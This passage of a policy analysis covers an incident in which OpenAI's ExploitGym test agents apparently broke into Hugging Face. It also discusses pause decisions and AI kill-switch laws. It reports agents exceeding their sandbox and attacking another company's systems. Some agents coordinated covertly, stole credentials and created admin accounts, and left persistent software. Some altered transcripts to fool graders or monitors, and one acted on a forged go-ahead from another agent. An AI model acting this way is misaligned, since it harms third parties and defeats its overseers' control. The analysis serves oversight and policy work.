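|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | No stop |
| 27 June | An alert leads to an ExploitGym run whose agents are probing the internal network and exchanging messages | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | The package server has failed, and agents have had administrator control of it | Take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild |
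| 7 July | The known weaknesses are closed | Resume the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in the day before | Ask Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to ExploitGym again | Begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Credentials the agents had collected match those stolen from Hugging Face | Tell Hugging Face and block the test completely |

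On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of the break-in. OpenAI realised three days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Why the run continued in June

OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff advised against stopping. Perhaps they thought the test was a harmless explanation for the alert, since ExploitGym has agents attack software and presumably sets off attack-detection tools from time to time. However, the responders had also found that the agents were exchanging messages and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone in closed sandboxes, so this showed that the isolation had failed, whatever the purpose of the test.

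Sharing answers also made the test less valuable, because it was meant to measure what one agent could do by itself. OpenAI would therefore have lost even less by stopping than it seemed.

The evidence of danger was scattered across teams. The team that saw unauthorised internet access in May had not seen agents take over a server. The leaders who handled the July outage knew about the server. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent to them, although both the May team and the June responders had come across the board.

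Each group could have judged its own evidence sensibly and still reached the wrong decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose that halting the tests would cost $2 million, a break-in at another company would do $50 million of damage, and stopping to investigate would prevent 80 per cent of that damage. By the rule from the first section, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 5 per cent. A responder who knows only about the June alert might put it at 2 per cent and let the run continue. If unauthorised internet access in May is four times as likely when the agents are dangerous as when they are not, a responder who also knows about it should raise the estimate to about 7.5 per cent and stop. If the server takeover is equally strong evidence, the estimate rises to about 25 per cent. These figures treat the signs as independent, and the rise would be smaller if the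 signs had a common harmless cause.

OpenAI also had no category for what its staff were seeing, and treated the events of 5 July as an outage and a security flaw. Responders found out how the agents had gained control of the server, closed that route and reported it to the software's maker. This is good practice against an outside intruder, who might give up, but it does not address why OpenAI's own agents were attacking its server or whether the next batch would do the same. OpenAI later accepted that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

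It is also unclear who could have ordered a stop. The on-call staff "advised", which suggests that the decision was somebody else's, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end a run. The managers of the platforms near Piper Alpha also waited for others to tell them to stop, but they knew whose order they were waiting for.

OpenAI's staff had neither hindsight nor a precedent to guide them. The company describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. It has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming the one on 27 June should have been. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it goes slightly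 further and says they "should have".

OpenAI did stop another model in time. Its post on models that work for long periods describes an internal model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture and then behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, improved the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI says it could do this because it had limited and monitored the model's use from the start. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, numbered in the tens of thousands, and the company was not using its best monitors on them.

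### The restart of 7 July

Stopping the run on 27 June would have protected Hugging Face only if OpenAI had then run no more tests until it understood what the agents were doing. The agents that broke in belonged to tests that OpenAI started ten days later.

The company had a second opportunity to do this on 5 July, when it took the server offline and some tests paused while responders worked. At that point the agents had lost their message board, their stolen credentials and their known routes to the internet. Two days later OpenAI resumed the tests, and according to METR it launched several large experiments in which many agents ran for days.

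The agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart and had a new message board by the following evening. The model behind most of the attack had learned from training runs in which agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet, and OpenAI thinks that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. Rebuilding the server removed what the agents had left there but did not change the model's learned behaviour.

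The restart was therefore probably a worse mistake than the decision of 27 June. By then OpenAI had more evidence and had already borne most of the losses from stopping. It should have checked that the danger had gone before restarting, as with a machine after an emergency stop, but it had checked the server and not the agents.

### Five and a half hours

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and created a new administrator account. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customers' data.

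The runs were on OpenAI's own machines, so the delay was mostly in recognising the danger and deciding what to do. But responders apparently had no single command to end every run of a certain kind. They stopped active runs first and did not fully block new ones until 20 July. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task.

The company then shut down the models as well as the test. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work using the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible, and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. Finding all the copies it wanted to stop had taken OpenAI more than a week, even though it owned every machine involved. The version found on 29 July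 had handled little traffic, and OpenAI does not connect it with any harm.

The agents stopped once somebody decided to stop them, and OpenAI's report mentions no agent that tried to prevent staff from ending its run. The maths tests in which models resisted shutdown therefore have little bearing on this case.

### What remained after the agents stopped

Stopping the runs ended the agents' decisions and commands. It did not undo what they had already done, and responders had to deal with several kinds of remains:

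- Credentials. A password or key that an agent has copied still works after the agent is gone. Hugging Face had to cancel its own, and had replaced two of them before OpenAI got in touch.
- Accounts and access on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.
- Files in other people's accounts. The agents had used a hijacked account at an unnamed company to store data and tools. They had also put copies of private Hugging Face data in public datasets.
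- Running programs. Agents had left software on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every few seconds. Some agents also arranged for information about the test's grader to reach the message board after their own runs had ended.
- Model weights. OpenAI moved the weights of the affected models into restricted storage and deleted the copies in their original locations. It told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model.

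Other agents can use these remains. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key and software that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger from what they left behind. Agents also passed on their work deliberately. One that had helped found the message board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, and the new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

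Locking up the weights is reversible. It keeps the model available to investigators, but a thief could still steal the weights or a later employee could switch the model on. METR did not examine whether the model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. If the model had done so, isolating its weights would not remove that influence.

In October OpenAI said that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure comes from a review that covered more than the July attack, but it gives some idea of how long an operator can spend finding out what its agents did before they were stopped.

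### Reversing the default

In June the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule would have been fast enough on 19 July if the alert had counted as severe. Even if staff had taken 30 minutes to receive the alert and another 30 to consider it, they would have paused the runs at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents started reading the stored secrets. The rule's effect on 27 June is harder to judge, because responders might have called the alert false once they traced it to a hacking test. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate,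 including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would have covered what the responders found in June.

The rule works only if monitors detect the problem. OpenAI uses AI systems to read its models' written reasoning as they work, but it had not applied these monitors to the tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitors, so their ability to catch it is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms they raise.

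Agents could also interfere with the record monitors read. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents it studied had at some point altered their transcripts to show a different action from the one they took. These were small trials meant to fool the test's grader, and the preparations were visible in the same transcripts. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from those METR received.

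OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to stop agents without a human decision, a mechanism Bostrom calls a tripwire. It is already working on a way to terminate agents automatically if paged staff do not respond. This seems a good use of a tripwire for tests inside a company, because a false alarm wastes some computing time and no outsider depends on the result.

Some agents also decided for themselves whether to stop. One hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's system because it thought the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Others refused to join in, and a few tried to halt the transfer of private data. OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Forged shutdown requests pose the same problem, except that here the forged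 permission was to continue.

### The August pause

After the break-in, OpenAI paused much more than the tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems by itself, an ability OpenAI classes as a critical danger.

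| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What it required before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stronger isolation, approved for each type of work separately |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
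| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The new safety and security requirements, and more evidence that models behaved as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal tool-using work on its most capable models | Repairs to flaws found by attacking its own systems, and no internet access |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward it for succeeding. Pausing it was sensible because models use tools during this stage and can learn bad habits from it.

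Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold. Customers kept the models they already had, so the pause needed no fallback and didn't cause the kind of collateral damage that the Fable 5 shutdown did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the largest run had restarted but that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

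OpenAI describes the cost as "great" but gives no sum. It does say that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use while they run. If the number of computers is fixed, about a sixth of the capacity for that work goes to monitoring. Over a year, that equals losing two months, or about four times the length of the August pause. Continuous close monitoring may therefore cost more than a brief stop.

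OpenAI declined a nearly free pause in June and accepted an expensive one in August, so cost cannot explain both decisions. By August everyone at the company knew the danger was real, and its leaders, who had all the evidence, made the decision to pause themselves.

A longer pause also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic might now release models on different schedules while both were preparing to go public. On 14 August, Anthropic's position was that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But by the end of the month it had announced a partial pause, halting external hacking tests and suspending its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Neither company stopped all its development, and each decided for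 itself what to stop.

### The September pause

The August precautions failed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the model and paused its most capable models again. The date follows from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes the company as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited 18 days to pause, but this is probably a misprint for the 20th.

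The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that shortly before this pause, it had emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. The agents had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

This time OpenAI tested the repaired system before relying on it, by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents escaped from strengthened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training and internal use of the models. It now trains its most advanced models without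 internet access.

That restart was much better than the one in July, when OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and waited to see what happened. But the tests found many weaknesses that remained after the hardening in August, so many that the tests probably missed some. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

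Outside evidence is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a trial review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI alone decided when each pause should end, though a bill that followed the July incident would give the government a role in such decisions.

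## Laws that would require or order an AI shutdown

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House. The bill is meant to ensure that the largest AI developers can shut their models down and that the federal government can order them to do so. Congress has not passed it.

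Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would order a shutdown through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would also write the detailed rules. The developer would keep control of its servers and carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency points out, the government would not have a shutdown button of its own.

### Which models the bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover only the largest systems. The computing power used to develop the model must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others, for example over the internet, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have 90 days from enactment to revise these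 definitions and then update them every year.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it may leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. On a literal reading, the bill would not cover Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest, however much the model earned in 2026. A developer that replaced its main model every year might never come under the law. CISA could prevent this by rewriting the definition, or by treating a new model as a version of an older one that had earned enough.

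A hospital that only uses a model has no duties under the bill, but a cloud company that resells one might if it earns enough from it.

### What developers would have to be able to do

CISA would have to require each covered developer to maintain four abilities:

- to stop the model from answering requests
- to end users' access to it
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- to shut the model down.

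CISA must also consider requiring a graduated response, with measures that match the severity and immediacy of the danger. For example, the bill says the developer could slow the model down, limit its computing power, disable one of its functions, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. These examples closely follow the ladder of control capabilities. When writing the rules, CISA must consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

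According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would establish a graduated response, but its text only requires CISA to consider one. CISA could lawfully require an off switch without requiring a fallback. The first rules are due within 90 days, which is very little time to work out how a hospital would move to another model. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model could come up to three months after those rules.

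### What would count as an incident

The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident", which means that a model has done one of four things:

- It has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It has done something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It has hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
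- It has pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any damage, so the government could often act early. However, the bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing".

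Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that the OpenAI break-in and the Fable 5 dispute caused, but neither clearly meets the definition. In June the government feared that people would misuse Fable 5, which had not disobeyed anyone or done any known damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could cover the whole episode.

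The poor fit may be partly due to timing. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors had most of the text ready before the incident was public, which weakens the criticism, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

### Orders, appeals and fines

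Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The developer must preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the secretary reports to Congress.

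| Step | Time the bill allows |
|---|---|
| The developer reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The secretary decides whether to issue an order | No limit |
| The developer preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable |
| The developer asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The secretary answers | 5 days; silence counts as a refusal |
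| The developer asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| The secretary lifts the order | No provision |

Asking the secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order.

A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Other breaches carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the larger fine would be roughly 15 times that. But $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earned more than that from one model could pay the fine out of its revenue and keep the model running. The government would then have to rely on the courts, where the bill lets the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction. In June Anthropic feared criminal penalties,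 and that fear probably did more to make it obey quickly than a fine would have.

### A model in hospitals and banks

Suppose hospitals use a covered model to check drug doses, and banks use it to screen payments for fraud. The developer's monitors show that the model, while working as an agent for a bank, has edited a settings file to raise the limit on payments it may release without human approval. Nobody authorised the change, but it has not yet caused any financial loss.

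1. *Finding.* The developer first has to rule out an engineer's mistake. It can restrict the model at once on its own initiative, but the bill requires only a report within 15 days. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. The banks may notice the change too, but the bill gives them no way to start the process.

2. *Determination.* Unauthorised changes to safety restrictions are on the bill's list, but only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal. The developer could object that the model was trying to clear payments quickly, as the bank had asked. CISA would need the developer's records to judge this. It can demand them by subpoena, which takes more time.

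3. *Choosing the measure.* CISA could order the developer to take away the model's access to settings and payments and leave it to check doses. This would disrupt very little, but it relies on the remaining restrictions in a model that has just removed one. An earlier version might have the same tendency.

4. *Notice.* If CISA orders a full shutdown, the developer has to tell users as soon as practicable, but not before the model stops. Some hospitals might learn of the order when their software fails. Pharmacists can check doses by hand, but more slowly, and a bank that cannot screen payments must delay them or accept more fraud.

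5. *Fallback.* The hospitals could move to an earlier version if the developer still runs it and CISA's rules require this. They may first have to test it on their own cases. If they all turn to the same competitor, it may not have enough computing power for them.

6. *Verification.* The developer has to stop the model on every cloud platform that offers it and satisfy CISA that it has done so. OpenAI needed more than a week just to find the copies on its own machines.

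7. *Restart.* The developer trains a repaired version and asks for permission to release it. The bill does not state what it must prove, who must test the repair or how long CISA may take. Presumably the secretary can withdraw the order, but nothing requires a periodic review, and the order does not expire.

The last step, a full shutdown, could be the most expensive. If it cost hospitals and banks $40 million a day (an invented figure), the loss would pass $100 million on the third day, the threshold at which a model's own unintended damage counts as an incident under the bill. By the end of the week in which the developer can request reconsideration and wait for an answer, the loss would be $280 million. An order as long as the Fable 5 shutdown, about 18 days, would cost $720 million. If removing access to settings and payments cost $2 million a day, the total over the same 18 days would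 be $36 million.

CISA must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the secretary need not consider it when issuing an order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. In the rule p × r × D > C, that standard covers the damage a shutdown would prevent but omits C, the harm the shutdown would cause. A sensible official would consider the effect on hospitals anyway, but two added sentences could require the secretary to weigh the harm of a shutdown and to renew any order every few days.

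### California: leaving the decision to the developer

*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier attempt at such a law, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. Before training a model that would cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down promptly. This duty covered training as well as use, including for modified versions that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's resources, which would have provided a second means of shutdown outside the developer's control.

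SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to write down in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down. OpenAI could have used such a list on 27 June, when its staff found agents exchanging messages and let them continue. The bill covered models from the start of training, so the requirement would have applied even though the model was unreleased. But OpenAI would have written the list itself, and might not have foreseen this behaviour any better than its monitors did.

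### The EU: a local stop and a power over the market

The EU's AI Act contains two different powers. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Of the laws compared here, only this one mentions a safe state. The stop is also local, so in the hypothetical case a hospital could switch off its own dose checker while other hospitals kept theirs, if the law classed the checker as high-risk. The banks might have no such right, because the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out fraud detection.

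Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer binding commitments instead. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This procedure suits a product that regulators have studied for months, but it sets no timetable for dealing with a model that has suddenly started to behave dangerously.

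### The UK: switching off a data centre

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, with one independent. ControlAI, a campaign group that also supports the American bill, says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the text.

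A minister could act if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach of important computer systems and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament their reasons and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

The amendment covers several things that the American bill leaves out. Data centre operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises and have a secure channel for receiving orders. Before resuming operations after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence. If ministers stepped in because an operator had failed to comply, that operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, and the court could award compensation.

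But shutting down a data centre is a crude measure, because the centre may also hold the records of a hospital that has never used the dangerous model. The amendment does not require a fallback. Ministers could stop one AI system instead of the whole data centre, but the amendment gives them no milder option than that. A British order would also not reach a model that serves British hospitals from a data centre in Virginia.

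Sobel told MPs that the power would cover AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records. But the amendment's text applies only to AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so it would usually exclude models still in development. Like the American bill, it would probably not have covered OpenAI's test agents.

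The Commons debated the amendment and many others on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in his own amendment, so the Commons apparently did not add the first one to the bill. The bill already let ministers give directions for national security purposes, and these might cover some of the same emergencies.

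| Proposal or law | Who decides | What stops | Protection for dependent users | Conditions for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered model, or access to it | Notice; CISA must consider requiring backups | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Training and use of a covered model | Developer must consider critical infrastructure | None |
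| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | Halt in a safe state | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | None specified | None |
| UK amendment | A government minister | A data centre or an AI system in it | None specified | Incident report and measures against recurrence |

### The case for a duty and an authority

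Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, whom Lieu's office quotes, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. So far, companies' ability to do so has not been the main problem. Anthropic took two models offline within five hours, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents weeks before it did. But a company can neglect its off switch as its systems grow, because maintaining one costs money and customers rarely ask about it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects customers to value off switches, and predicts that developers with good ones will win business in riskier markets. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build them even without a law.

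The argument about authority is stronger. Lieu's office says that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would name the official in charge, define the trigger, allow partial measures and provide an appeal. But it would not limit export law, so a government could still send a letter like the one in June to stop a model like Fable 5 without a covered incident.

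### Who should hold the switch

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch for advanced models but leave its use to the developer. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge," Kennedy says in Fox 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

Developers can act faster than a government department and know their systems better. But they may wait too long, because others bear much of the damage. Officials lose little from a shutdown, so they may order one too readily. The American bill handles this reasonably well by letting either side act, but a developer that expects an order might wait for one, as the managers of platforms near Piper Alpha did. An order would make the shutdown easier for the developer to explain to customers and shareholders.

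Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a government-mandated switch over any communications technology is extraordinarily dangerous if abused. He also sees a threat to free speech. A government that disliked a chatbot's political answers could look for an incident to justify switching it off. The bill's defenders can point to the required finding, the report to Congress and the court review.

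These safeguards are weakest in the first week. The secretary who issues the order also decides any request to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The developer can go to court at once, but the bill does not require the court to rule quickly. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to check the government's reasons. A developer must be able to suspend any user whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the model's terms of service, and the secretary can order such suspensions after an incident. The requirement of proportionality should prevent the worst uses of this power if a court enforces it in time.

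### A false baseline of safety

Thierer also warns that companies may do no more than the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Newsom similarly thought that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest models and smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Companies can do more than the legal minimum, and a company with no off switch would have to add one. Even so, the bill makes Thierer's concern more plausible because it requires the ability to stop a model but does not require drills. Knight Capital would have met a similar requirement on the morning of its losses, but it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. CISA could ask for something like the safety case that offshore operators have had to submit since Piper Alpha, and could require it to include a timed exercise with a few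 hospitals and banks.

Bill Gates objects that a kill switch is "not enough" and urges companies to monitor their models continuously and automatically, Fox 13 Seattle reports. The two measures complement each other, but the bill covers the shutdown order in far more detail than detection. Under its 15-day deadline, most fast-moving emergencies could end before the government heard of them.

### The switch as a target

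A command that stops a model in thousands of hospitals would attract anyone who wants to disrupt them. An attacker could stop the model in all of them by stealing the developer's credentials or sending the developer a convincing fake order. According to Reason, worries about a single point of failure helped to defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. In the Commons debate in June, one MP said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these could have disabled public transport. In 2024, Slashdot reported on a proposal for AI chips that a regulator could disable remotely, and noted that criminals might exploit the mechanism.

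The AI Kill Switch Act carries less of this risk than remotely controlled chips would, because the developer carries out every order. Hosted models already have an off switch of some kind, as Anthropic demonstrated. The bill would add a new channel for outsiders to request a shutdown but, unlike the UK amendment, does not require that channel to be secure.

If developers built a shutdown switch that worked independently of the model's own servers, attackers would have another way to stop the service. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people in charge. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail, but one that worked from outside, for instance by cutting the power, would not need them.

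An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a switch would prevent $2 billion of damage in an emergency that has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, which makes it worth $40 million a year. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each year that an attacker will trigger it, at a cost of $300 million, the expected loss is $30 million a year, leaving a net value of $10 million. Now suppose that a second person with a separate key has to confirm each order. This cuts the chance of a successful attack to 1 per cent, but the delay loses a tenth of the benefit. The switch is now worth $36 million a year and the expected loss is $3 million, so its net value rises to $33 million. The second key is a bad idea only if emergencies move so fast that the delay loses most of the benefit.

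### Standards of decision

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, October 2026) criticises lawmakers' plans for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first two points, since it names the official and lists the measures. However, it does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping it from answering requests.

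It is much vaguer about when an order is justified. Three of the four kinds of incident have no minimum severity. In the ShutdownMod trials, models failed to comply with shutdown requests in 1.4 per cent of cases drawn from real developers' conversations. If users sent a covered model 10,000 genuine stop requests a day and it failed at the same rate, it would fail 140 times a day, and each failure might count as interference with a lawful instruction. If so, the developer would have to report all of them, and the secretary could issue an order over any one. A serious warning would be easy to miss among so many reports.

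CISA could set a minimum severity in its rules, for example by counting only failures that involve critical infrastructure or recur after a repair. Officials could publish the general standard but keep the monitoring details secret, so that a model could not learn to stay just below the threshold.

### Prospects in Congress

In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will hold the majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the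 60 votes most bills need there, and President Trump could veto the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in kill switches but considers the timing uncertain.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his bill quickly, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, refused. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. Lieu's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, though an order to shut down the underlying model would still stop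 the software from working.

Senate negotiators have also considered letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would override state AI laws, a provision many Democrats oppose. If officials blocked a model before its release, no hospital or bank would yet depend on it, so the decision would mainly hurt the developer. But officials would have to decide from test results alone.

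## Stopping an AI that no developer can reach: the last-resort options

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because every request went through computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer loses this control when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. It also loses control if somebody steals the weights or the model copies them to other machines. The developer can obey a shutdown order by stopping its own servers, but the other copies keep running.

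*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Michael Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three drastic responses: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, quickly and worldwide. He found none of them reliable. Governments could instead shut down particular data centres or require chips that run only with a licence, but they would have to prepare for both long before an emergency.

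### What an order to the developer leaves running

Most people who run a published model run it legally, on machines they own. Each can switch off only their own copy, so the authorities would have to find and persuade thousands of owners. Shutdown is harder still if a model has copied itself, because the machines' owners may not know it is there. Vox notes that the leading models already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any server it had access to.

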